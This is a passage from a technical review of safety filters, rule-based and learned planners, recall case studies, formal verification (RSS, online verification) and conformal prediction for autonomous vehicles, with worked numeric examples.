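for every starting situation $s$ in the safe set. $V^{\pi,\phi}$ is the long-run reward of the model with the filter $\phi$ switched on, and $V^{*}_{\text{safe}}$ is the best reward that any model could earn without ever failing. The reason is fairly simple: a perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so it rules out no safe way of driving, and it lets no unsafe action through.

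The proof requires a perfect filter that runs both during and after training. It also requires training to start in the safe set, rewards to be bounded, and the environment to follow the same laws throughout. In traffic, the hardest condition to meet is that a perfect filter exists, because an action counts as safe only if every possible outcome stays in the safe set, and a neighbouring driver could nearly always swerve into the car. Engineers would have to assume limits on what other drivers do, as RSS does.

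Oh and colleagues tested safety filters during the training of a simulated wheeled robot on two tasks, repeating the training five times for each method. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before accepting each action. It allowed no safety violations during training, and the robot's final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. This robot is always safe once it stops, so such a filter is much easier to build for it than for a car on a motorway. A second filter, based on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

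*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned filter on a simulated humanoid robot and states that the optimality result doesn't guarantee the safety of the deployed controller. In one walking task, the robot achieved a 99.95 per cent safety rate and kept 97 per cent of the reward it earned without a filter. The walking model's own reward doesn't include safety, so safety doesn't compete with the task as the penalties in ChauffeurNet did.

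A drone experiment comes closest to varying training and checking independently. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. They set the position limits slightly inside the path, so following it exactly would break them. The filter looked 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept the drone within its limits. In some versions, the reward also included a penalty for needing correction:

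$$r=\exp\bigl(-2\lVert p-p_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\bigr)-\alpha\,\lVert u-\tilde u\rVert^2$$

Here, $p$ is the drone's position, $p_{\text{ref}}$ its target position, $u$ the proposed command and $\tilde u$ the corrected one. The table shows how well the trained drones followed the path, scored out of 250.

| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
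| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 |
| Filter on, small penalty for corrections ($\alpha=1$) | 214 | 31 |
| Filter on, larger penalty for corrections ($\alpha=10$) | 211 | 211 |

In the final tests, every drone broke a limit when the filter was off, including those trained with penalties, and none did when it was on. So the check still helped models trained on the rules in this experiment. Training with penalties also reduced the performance lost to the filter, raising the score with the filter on from 200 to 210. Training with the filter on added at most another 4 points, which is small compared with the variation between tests.

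Filtering during training mainly made learning safer and faster. It cut the share of training steps that broke a limit from between 67 and 83 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The fastest filtered version needed about a seventh as many steps as the fastest unfiltered one to reach 80 per cent of its final performance, although each step took around five times as long to compute.

The model that dropped from 214 to 31 had learned to fly with the filter's corrections and could not follow the path without them. The larger penalty prevented this drop, but not the limit violations. On a real drone, with the filter always on, the model trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 312 for the model trained with a penalty alone and 264 for the model trained with neither.

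*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the model learns to work with it and avoid unnecessary corrections. This weakens one of the best arguments for a separate check, that engineers can change it without retraining the model. A planner trained behind an RSS filter that assumes braking at 6 m/s² has learned to drive 40.6 m behind another car at 20 m/s. If an engineer lowered the value to 4 m/s², the filter would keep correcting the planner until the gap reached 62.6 m.

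## How each design copes with rare situations

Most nuPlan drives are routine, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how a planner handles rare events. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues searched the Val14 test set and found 51 scenes where the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored below 60. The simulation was at fault in 28 of them, for example because the ego vehicle started off the road. In another 13, the planner made basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. None of the scenes required the car to change lanes through traffic.

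Supporters of embedded rules argue that physical limits apply even in situations missing from the training data. For example, a lorry of a type that appears in no recording still cannot stop instantly. Liao and colleagues claim that safe-distance inputs improve SafeCast's forecasts in edge cases. Supporters of output checks reply that a rule inside a model can fail along with the model, so only a separate check still works when the model is wrong. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls the company's validation layer a "hard backstop" and favours data over "brittle human priors" inside the models.

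Critics of both designs point out that the rules must be written in advance, and that the rare cases are the ones the rule writers didn't foresee. Hallgarten and colleagues make this criticism of rule-based planners. It can also apply to a whole robotaxi system. For example, CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (2026) describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs.

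In each of three earlier recalls, the company traced a collision to a wrong prediction. Nobody was hurt in these collisions. The companies did not publish the designs of their predictors, so any judgement about what would have helped is an inference.

### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along the central turning lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo gave this account to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles.

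According to the filing, the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned, so the pickup stayed at an angle instead of swinging into line behind the tow truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to this "persistent orientation mismatch" but doesn't give the path the software predicted.

A standard motion model can easily go wrong here. The kinematic decoders described earlier move a vehicle along its heading. Suppose the pickup travels straight ahead at 10 m/s with its body tilted 15 degrees towards the turning lane. Over two seconds, a model that moves it along its body predicts a sideways shift of

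$$20\times\sin 15^\circ\approx5.2\ \text{m},$$

which is more than the width of a lane. The forecast shows the travel lane clearing, while the real pickup stays partly in it. A model that expected the pickup to fall into line behind the tow truck would make a similar mistake.

A hard layer of this kind would be worse than no layer, because it could not output the true path even if the training data contained examples. If it took the heading from the direction of travel instead, it would get the path right but the outline wrong. At 15 degrees to the road, a pickup 6 m long and 2 m wide takes up about 3.5 m of the road's width. The laws of physics still apply in this scene, and a model of a trailer with a steered axle would fit it well, but an engineer would have had to anticipate the need for one.

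An output check would have helped only if it didn't reuse the wrong forecast. The simple check used by Le Large and colleagues assumes that every road user keeps its present velocity. This was roughly true of the pickup, so the check would probably have predicted the collision. A different car running the same software hit the same pickup within minutes, which shows that such errors are far from independent.

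### The articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h). The bus had two sections connected by a flexible joint, and as it pulled out of a stop in front of the car, its rear section hid the front one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, but the bus was slowing down and the car braked too late.

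A motion model probably contributed to this crash. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* says the software predicted that the rear section would follow the path it had predicted for the front, which is sensible for a vehicle with a joint. But if the rear section is slowing, the front must be slowing too, and the car could measure the rear directly. A model that used the visible rear section to correct its estimate of the hidden front would have helped.

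Whether a check would have helped again depends on its forecast. Suppose the car and the bus are both travelling at 8 m/s, 12 m apart, when the bus starts braking at 2 m/s². The check looks two seconds ahead. If it uses the forecast that the bus will hold 8 m/s, it never detects a problem, and the car hits the bus after about 3.5 seconds. If it uses the measured speed of the rear section, it predicts a collision two seconds after the braking starts, when the gap is 8 m and the car is closing at 4 m/s. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² then takes only 4 m.

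### The car that stopped

On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a passenger car slowly pulled out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. The robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car, but the car stopped in the shoulder lane to give way. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox blamed an "inaccurately confident prediction".

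A physical motion model would not have helped, because the other car could either stop or drive on. A hard conduct rule would have given the right forecast, since drivers leaving a driveway must give way and this one did, but it would have been dangerous if the driver had pulled out. The planner needed to choose a plan that was safe in either case, as the better of the two planners tested by Bouzidi and colleagues does. A check could similarly test the swerve against both a car that stops and one that continues. If it tested only against the forecast the predictor rated most likely, it would have approved the swerve.

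Zoox's first remedy was a simple rule outside the model. Two days after the crash, the company confirmed in simulation that the problem arose only above 40 mph (64 km/h). It then put its cars back on the road in areas with lower maximum speeds, about a week before the corrected software was ready. This illustrates the main practical argument for external rules, that engineers can change them quickly. The lower speeds also gave the cars more room for error. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs 20 m to stop from 40 mph but only 11 m from 30 mph.

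### Forecasting drivers who break rules

Zoox's software predicted that another driver would break a rule, but the driver obeyed it. A predictor whose forecasts must obey conduct rules will wrongly predict that a driver will follow a rule when the driver is about to break it.

Suppose the ego vehicle and a van approach a junction on different roads, both at 15 m/s and both 45 m from the point where their paths cross. The ego vehicle has a green light. The van has a red one, with a stop line 10 m before the crossing point, and we assume a 2 per cent chance that its driver will ignore it. The planner can hold its speed, or it can slow at 2 m/s² for three seconds and then speed up again at the same rate. Slowing leaves the ego vehicle 9 m short of the crossing point when the van gets there, and costs 1.2 seconds. If the planner treats a collision as equal to 1,000 seconds of delay, the expected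 costs are:

| Plan | Chance of violation 2% | Chance set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 s | 0 s |
| Slow down | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |

Slowing down has a much lower expected penalty than holding speed at the true probability, and at any probability above 0.12 per cent. When the probability is set to zero, the planner holds its speed, which leads to about 20 collisions over 1,000 such encounters. Slowing down every time would add 20 minutes in total.

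In practice, a planner that slowed for every vehicle approaching a red light would be annoying to ride in and to follow. It can do better by waiting a second to see whether the van brakes. By then the van is 20 m from its stop line. Suppose that only one in 50 of the drivers who do stop would still not be braking at that point. If the van isn't braking, the chance that it will run the light becomes

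$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times0.02}\approx 51\%.$$

The ego vehicle is now 30 m from the crossing point and needs 14 m for an emergency stop, so it can still stop in time. But if the initial probability is zero, the same calculation gives zero whatever the van does. The planner then detects the danger only when the van crosses the line. At that point both vehicles are 10 m from the crossing point, and the ego vehicle can no longer stop in time.

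Physical limits and conduct rules can contradict each other. If the van is still doing 15 m/s when it is 10 m from the line, it would have to brake at 11.25 m/s² to stop there. A predictor that caps braking at 8 m/s² and also forbids running a red light would have no permitted forecast, even though the van must do something.

A check that assumes constant velocity ignores traffic lights, which helps in this scene. It predicts a collision two seconds ahead, just as the van's failure to brake becomes suspicious. Over 1,000 encounters, it would trigger about 40 emergency stops, roughly half of them for drivers who would have stopped anyway. A check that used the rule-bound predictor's forecasts would trigger none of these stops.

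Softer rules, such as safe-distance inputs and training penalties, still allow a predictor to forecast violations. RuleFuser does too, and it performed well when moved between Boston and Singapore. However, it relies on rules most where it has the least training data, so its predictions assume the most rule-following in unfamiliar places.

Planners can also be trained on generated violations. ScenePilot, a scene generator built by Ruan and colleagues, creates conflicts that are hard but physically avoidable. Three planners trained by reinforcement learning crashed in an average of 93 per cent of runs on its red-light scenes. After one of these planners was trained further on such scenes, its collision rate on separate test routes fell from 75 per cent to zero, in about 40 cases. However, the planner receives only the distance to its next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate and whether a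 vehicle is in front. It has no direct information about cross traffic, so it probably learned a safer way through such junctions rather than how to recognise a red-light runner.

### interPlan and later tests

Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan, a set of 80 altered nuPlan scenes, to test rare situations more widely. They added construction zones, crashed and parked vehicles, pedestrians who step out near bus stops, and routes that require lane changes in light or heavy traffic. PDM-Closed scored 92 on ordinary scenes and 42 on interPlan. The five learned planners scored between 4 and 25 on interPlan.

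Even a score of 42 overstates how well PDM-Closed drove. It scored 62 on the 30 lane-change scenes because it drove smoothly and hit nothing, but it never reached the required lane in any of them. In the pedestrian scenes it scored 48, while the much simpler Intelligent Driver Model scored 66. PDM-Closed evaluates speeds over only the next two seconds, and in two scenes it could no longer avoid a pedestrian by the time the conflict came within that horizon. In another, it swerved around the pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting.

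Hallgarten and colleagues also tried a mixed planner, in which a language model chose a manoeuvre and PDM-Closed carried it out. The best version scored 53, while language models that generated the trajectory themselves scored 16 to 22.

A newer test, SemanticPlan, uses language models to control some of the other road users. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, wrote instructions for these road users and placed them in more than 230 nuPlan scenes of over 50 types. One part of the test focuses on collisions. The table combines its results with interPlan scores from Hallgarten and colleagues, Le Large and colleagues, and *RAD-LAD*. Higher is better in every column.

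| Planner | Type | interPlan | SemanticPlan, safety | SemanticPlan, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rule-based | 31 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| RAD | Rule-based | 72 | not tested | not tested |
| PlanTF | Learned | 32 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 25 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 37 | not tested | not tested |
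| LAD | Learned | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| PDM-Hybrid | Mixed | 42 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Mosaic | Mixed | 54 | not tested | not tested |
| RAD-LAD | Mixed | 74 | not tested | not tested |

The rise from 42 for PDM-Closed to 72 for RAD came largely from better rules. RAD looks for new routes at every step, considers neighbouring lanes and relaxes the penalties for leaving its lane when something blocks the way. Its candidates also include typical trajectories taken from recordings, so it isn't purely hand-written. *RAD-LAD* concludes that many scenes labelled "hard" only require a planner that can change lanes. This is a fair but partial reply to the critics, because RAD's designers wrote these rules after interPlan had shown where PDM-Closed failed, whereas a robotaxi meets rare events before anyone has published a benchmark of them.

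*RAD-LAD* also argues that situations that depend on social norms or an unclear right of way need a model with some understanding of language, because better rules cannot handle them. The interPlan results give this claim little support. Adding the language-based planner LAD to RAD raised the score by only two points, though interPlan may contain few such scenes.

In SemanticPlan's collision scenes, Diffusion Planner made more progress than PDM-Closed but was much less safe. Simulating each candidate trajectory and rejecting those that collide can work even in a strange scene, because avoiding a person in the road doesn't require an explanation of why they are there. The Intelligent Driver Model's low safety score shows that rules alone don't guarantee this. PLUTO, which trains with collision penalties, scored 0.66 for safety, between PDM-Closed and the purely imitative PlanTF. The pedestrians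 in these scenes follow precomputed movements and don't react to the planner under test, so some collisions may be artificial.

Other SemanticPlan scenes test whether a car follows a police officer's instructions, keeps out of places it should avoid and uses its horn sensibly. In these scenes, Gu and colleagues added a language model to the Intelligent Driver Model, which raised the overall score from 0.35 to 0.39. When they also let the language model order a stop, the penalty for breaking the scenes' special rules fell from 0.56 to 0.15, but progress fell from 0.60 to 0.40 and the overall score to 0.31. Braking is the usual fallback when a check rejects a plan, and in these scenes it often left the car stuck.

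If the road is clear, a collision check would also approve a plan that ignores a police officer. The problem extends beyond simulation. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026) reports that one of the recalls concerned junctions where people direct the traffic.

In some tests, whether a planner is rule-based or learned is a poor guide to how often it crashes. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 difficult left turns across oncoming traffic and replayed them with seven planners. CARLA's built-in Autopilot crashed in 11 per cent and BehaviorAgent, a rule-based planner for the same simulator, in 77 per cent. Two learned planners, AIM-BEV and TransFuser, crashed in 15 and 16 per cent, while three simpler ones trained by reinforcement learning crashed in 57 to 88 per cent. Autopilot did best even though the generator had tuned the scenes to make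 it crash. The three weakest learned planners received only the four input numbers described above. The information a planner receives and the manoeuvres it can make may matter more here than whether it is rule-based or learned.

Mixed planners also need a fallback for when no proposed plan is acceptable. When neither of Mosaic's planners offers an acceptable plan, the car makes an emergency stop. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) instead hands control to a planner trained by reinforcement learning whenever all 15 of PDM-Closed's proposals score zero, because each would crash, leave the road or make no progress. These scores are easier to obtain than an estimate of how unfamiliar a scene is, and the learned planner may find a way around an obstacle that PDM-Closed cannot pass. But the learned planner tends to overfit to the drivers it trained against, which is a serious weakness in a backup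 for unusual traffic.

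## What can be guaranteed and under which assumptions

Tests in rare scenes can show how often a design fails, but they cannot prove that it never will. If a planner never breaks a rule in 1,000 randomly chosen test scenes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A guarantee needs a proof, and what engineers can prove depends on where the safety rule acts.

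A rule given to the model as an input guarantees nothing about the output. A training penalty can make violations rarer on average in scenes like the training scenes, but it can't rule out a violation in any particular scene. A hard layer, such as a barrier function, enforces the constraint in any scene where it receives the correct positions and speeds and some command satisfies the constraint. A layer that can run out of attempts, such as MaDE's correction, gives a weaker guarantee.

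An output check guarantees that every trajectory it accepts passes its test. The car can still crash if the check rejects a trajectory too late, so a useful proof must also cover the fallback.

### A proof that includes the fallback

The usual solution is to prepare the fallback before the car needs it. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, describe a program that sits between any planner and the car's controller, and they sketch a proof by induction:

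1. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place, where it can remain.
2. When the planner proposes a trajectory, the program considers only a short first part of it. It accepts this part only if it can add a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts where the part ends and stops the car in a safe place. The whole path must avoid every position that another road user could legally reach.
3. If the program cannot verify the new proposal in time, the car continues along the trajectory it accepted last, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at the end.

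A car with a verified manoeuvre in one planning cycle therefore also has one in the next, either a new manoeuvre or the old one. The argument doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it also covers a network that has learned nothing about other cars.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stalled lorry 30 m ahead, and its planner keeps producing plans that hold that speed. The fail-safe manoeuvre brakes at 4 m/s², which stops the vehicle in 12.5 m, and the program checks a new plan every 0.6 seconds.

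| Cycle | Gap now | Gap after 0.6 s at 10 m/s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 24 m | Accept |
| 2 | 24 m | 18 m | Accept |
| 3 | 18 m | 12 m | Reject, because stopping takes 12.5 m |

In the third cycle, the car carries out the manoeuvre it verified in the second. It starts braking 18 m from the lorry and stops 5.5 m short of it, although the planner never reacted to the lorry.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff's program finds the last moment at which the car can still avoid a collision, and starts the fail-safe manoeuvre then. In the example, the car would hold its speed for 1.75 seconds and then stop right behind the lorry.

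### Predicting every legal movement

A stalled lorry has only one position to avoid. For moving road users, the program uses reachability analysis, which calculates every state a system could reach from its present one:

$$R(t)=\{\,x(t)\;:\;x(0)\in X_0,\;\;u(\tau)\in U\ \text{for all}\ \tau\le t\,\}$$

$X_0$ contains every starting state that fits the sensor readings, $U$ contains every acceleration the road user can choose, and $x(t)$ is the resulting state.

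In their road tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that other vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s² and exceed a 50 km/h limit by at most 20 per cent. Under these limits, a car ahead that is travelling at 10 m/s and cannot reverse will move between 7.5 and 12.5 m in one second, between 10 and 29 m in two, and between 10 and 46 m in three. The range grows so quickly that few plans would pass if the program had to verify them over their full length.

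The program also has to limit which movements it considers. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, a dissertation that includes the 2020 study, explains the choice. If the program allowed for everything physically possible, an oncoming car could always swerve across the road, and the ego vehicle could never pass one on a two-lane road. If it considered only the most likely movements, it would miss the driver who does something else. Koschi and his co-authors therefore start from everything physically possible and remove what traffic law forbids, such as leaving the road or moving into a lane for oncoming traffic. The car satisfies "legal safety" if, at all times,

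$$\text{occ}(x(t))\cap\bigl(L(t)\cup Q\bigr)=\varnothing,$$

where $\text{occ}(x(t))$ is the ground the ego vehicle covers, $L(t)$ is the ground other road users could legally cover, and $Q$ is the area outside the road.

If the engineers forget a traffic rule, the program removes too few of other road users' possible movements, so the car becomes more cautious and the proof still holds. The proof also holds with the simplified motion models that make the calculation fast enough. These models allow road users more freedom than they really have, so a path that avoids all the movements they allow also avoids all the real ones.

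### Tests of online verification

Pek and colleagues used a BMW test car to record a left turn across oncoming traffic and a pedestrian stepping into the road, then ran the program on the recordings. They paired it with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The program prevented collisions in every pairing. At the junction, the car had to brake at up to 6 m/s² with the planner that ignored traffic, but it waited for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scenario, the car averaged 6.36 m/s with that planner and 6.09 m/s with an ordinary one. Each verification took 177 milliseconds on average.

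The pedestrian scene also shows how much the proof depends on the rules. By default, the program assumes that a pedestrian walking along the pavement will not cross in front of traffic. This man was looking at his phone, so the researchers relaxed that assumption for him. Without the change, the proof would not have covered what he did.

TUM's account of the work, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, quotes Althoff as saying that the module causes no loss of driving performance, but a few recorded scenes are not enough to establish that. Pek and Althoff provide better evidence from 127 experiments in a real car, some with a planner that chose speeds and swerved at random. The car avoided every collision, though the obstacles were foam dummies and simulated vehicles.

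The researchers also measured how often the program would interfere in ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17 km route near Munich four times, and the researchers checked the driving afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the program rejected 101 of 6,157 proposals, or 1.6 per cent.

| Reason for rejection | Number | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
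| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the program | 33 | Unjustified |
| Failure of the optimisation software | 14 | Unjustified |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 | Unjustified |

The missing right-of-way rules made the program too cautious, as expected from the theory. Counting the 18 rejections for uncertain measurements as justified is generous, since better sensors might have shown that the road was clear. Even so, the rate is low. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent. The car did not carry out that braking, so nobody behind it had to react.

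### What RSS proves

A similar proof for RSS shows that no two cars collide if every car always responds as the rules require. A rear car can hit the car in front only after the gap has fallen below the safe distance, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from that moment. If the rear car then responds properly, it either restores the safe distance or stops without a collision, and the argument repeats. They extend the proof to roads with several parallel lanes.

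Each car can work out its response to every neighbour separately and then obey the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation fast, but it works only if the responses never conflict. They can conflict where routes cross, because the response to one neighbour may require the car to stay on one path while the response to another requires a different path. RSS therefore needs extra definitions for junctions.

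*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses this result to justify an output check that switches to a simple, proven controller whenever the gap becomes too short.

RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, though the car may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with traffic on every side cannot escape if its neighbours steer into it, and that it could avoid such positions only by never leaving the car park. Under RSS, a driver or system that fails to respond properly is responsible for the collision, so a car that always responds properly is not to blame.

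In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) object that this way of assigning responsibility does not explicitly consider causes, which matter in court. They measure how much one road user's action reduces another's options for avoiding a collision, compared with the options that normally expected behaviour would leave. Suppose a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and leaves the pedestrian 20 safe options, when normal behaviour would have left 80. The robot's score is (80 − 20)/80, or 0.75, even if the pedestrian steps aside and nobody gets hurt.

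Pek and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that RSS assumes other people follow common-sense rules, and the car may still cause an accident when they don't. This is true, but their own proof assumes that other people obey traffic law, so it also stops applying when somebody doesn't. Koschi's summary makes the stronger claim that "safety is not compromised" even if others break the rules. When the program detects a violation, it adds the illegal behaviour to its forecast and looks for a new fail-safe manoeuvre, but the proof doesn't show that one will still exist.

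### When an assumption fails

In the running example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and RSS requires a gap of 62.6 m, assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Suppose the ego vehicle keeps exactly that gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s². It then stops in 20 m instead of 25 m, and the required distance becomes

$$20+1.5+\frac{23^2}{2\cdot4}-\frac{20^2}{2\cdot10}\approx67.6\ \text{m}.$$

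The gap is 5 m too short. If the ego vehicle accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², as RSS allows, it hits the front car at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). It would stop in time if it braked at 4.4 m/s², or if it held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating. One false assumption invalidates the proof, but the vehicle may still avoid a crash if the other assumptions are cautious.

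A slow response can be more dangerous than a front car with good brakes. If the response time rises from 1 second to 1.2 seconds, the required gap grows to 70.8 m. Dehler and colleagues warn that the delay of a remote server varies.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list many other ways for the numbers to be wrong. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but new tyres or brakes can raise the limit. The ego vehicle's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Slopes matter too. On a downhill slope of angle $\theta$ with a friction coefficient $\mu$, the best possible deceleration is

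$$a=g\,(\mu\cos\theta-\sin\theta).$$

On a level dry road with $\mu=0.8$, the maximum braking deceleration is 7.8 m/s². On ice with $\mu=0.1$ and a downhill gradient of 10 per cent, it is zero, so no following distance is long enough.

Koopman and colleagues, including one who worked at Mobileye's parent company, Intel, also found a case that the original formula misses. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but a car with much better brakes than the one in front can hit it before either has stopped. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s when the front one, a lorry, starts braking at its maximum of 4 m/s². The ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² for one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of 4.6 m, but the ego vehicle needs 9.6 m because it closes 3.5 m during the response time and another 6.1 m before the speeds match. The original proof assumes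 that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so the error could affect systems that fit the braking limits to each vehicle, as SafeCast does.

Online verification can fail in the same way. Pek and Althoff assumed that other vehicles brake at no more than 5 m/s², although a car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s². A car travelling at 13.9 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 12.1 m, but the verification program predicts that it will travel at least 19.3 m. The verification would therefore not cover an ordinary emergency stop. Engineers can raise the assumed limit, but the automated car would then have to keep a longer gap.

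Assuming the worst case everywhere would make the car very slow, so Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small regions and proving safety within each. The remaining risk is that the car picks the wrong region. *VLM-CASE* (2026) argues that safety margins set at design time are unsafe in some conditions and too cautious in others, so it adapts them to the situation using a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together. But when a learned model sets the margins, the guarantee depends on that model being right.

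### Objects the sensors miss

All of these proofs start from a list of the objects around the car. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if a vehicle ahead is missing from that list, nobody can guarantee that the car will follow RSS's rule against hitting someone from behind. A hard layer cannot enforce a margin for the missing vehicle, and a check cannot test the plan against it. Pek and Althoff explicitly assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

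Objects hidden from the sensors are easier to deal with than objects in view that the network fails to recognise. Koschi's method places an imaginary road user wherever the sensors cannot reach, for example behind a parked van, and plans as if it were real. Suppose a car's sensors reach 30 m around a bend and the car must allow for a stationary vehicle just out of sight. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it can travel at no more than about 14.3 m/s (52 km/h). The method works because the car can calculate which areas are out of view. It does not help if a camera has a clear view of a pedestrian and the network fails to recognise her, because the program then treats the space as empty.

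Engineers can reduce this risk with independent sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two separate systems to be able to detect every object, and aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours. If each system misses something dangerous once in about 32,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both miss it about once in a billion hours. But if 1 per cent of each system's failures have a shared cause, such as heavy spray, both fail together about once in three million hours.

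### Statistical guarantees

Nobody can prove that perception is always right, so engineers also try to measure how often it is wrong. This is impractical for fatal crashes. Koschi cites an estimate that a thousand cars would have to drive day and night for about 12 years to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a fatality rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers.

Conformal prediction makes a more modest promise that needs far less data. It adds a margin to a model's forecasts so that the true outcome falls inside the margin with a chosen probability. To set the margin, engineers run the finished model on $n$ recorded scenes that it did not train on, and sort its errors from smallest to largest. If they accept a miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin is the error at position

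$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a predictor's errors in nine scenes, two seconds ahead, are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.9 and 4.2 m. For a miss rate of 20 per cent, $k$ is 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest error, 1.9 m. The planner keeps out of a circle of that radius around each forecast position. If the next scene comes from the same source as the nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten errors. It therefore has at least an 80 per cent chance of being among the eight smallest, and so within 1.9 m. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, however large or opaque it is.

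The number of scenes limits how low a miss rate can be guaranteed. Nine scenes are too few to guarantee a miss rate of 5 per cent, because $k$ would be 10, which is more than the number of scenes. A guaranteed miss rate of one in a million would require at least 999,999 scenes.

The guarantee is also only an average over all scenes. If three quarters of the scenes are on motorways, where the margin always works, and the rest are at junctions, the margin could fail in 80 per cent of the junction scenes and still meet the 80 per cent target overall. The guarantee also applies to each forecast, not to a whole drive. A system that makes ten forecasts a second with 99 per cent coverage would miss about 360 times an hour.

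The guarantee does not hold under distribution shift, because the new scene no longer comes from the same distribution as the old ones. If rain made every error in the example 50 per cent larger, only six of the nine would fall within 1.9 m. The planner can also cause such a shift, since wider margins change how the ego vehicle drives, and other drivers react to that.

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, used conformal calibration to estimate the probability that a camera-controlled vehicle will stay safe over its next steps. They found that small forecasting errors add up over longer periods, until the images the model predicts no longer resemble its training data and its risk estimates become unreliable. Their program detects this shift and adjusts the safety model during use, without labelled examples. Under shift, the adjusted models stayed accurate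 and raised far fewer false alarms. However, the standard conformal proof covers only a model that does not change after calibration. The tests used simulations of a racing car and a pole-balancing task, and small physical cars on a track, so they are weak evidence about road traffic.

### Standards and regulations

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic systems, covers hardware failures and software bugs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car with neither can still crash because its software makes a bad driving decision. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Koopman and colleagues describe how it sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. The aim is to enlarge the set of scenarios known to be safe. A proof can add scenarios to that set only if its assumptions hold in them.

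IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of foreseeable behaviour that a safety model has to make assumptions about, including how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't set the values, so a company could follow the standard whether it assumed maximum braking of 8 or 10 m/s².

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for manufacturers to argue, with evidence about things like training data and testing, that the remaining risk from a learned component is acceptably low. Statistical evidence fits this requirement better than it would fit a demand for proof.

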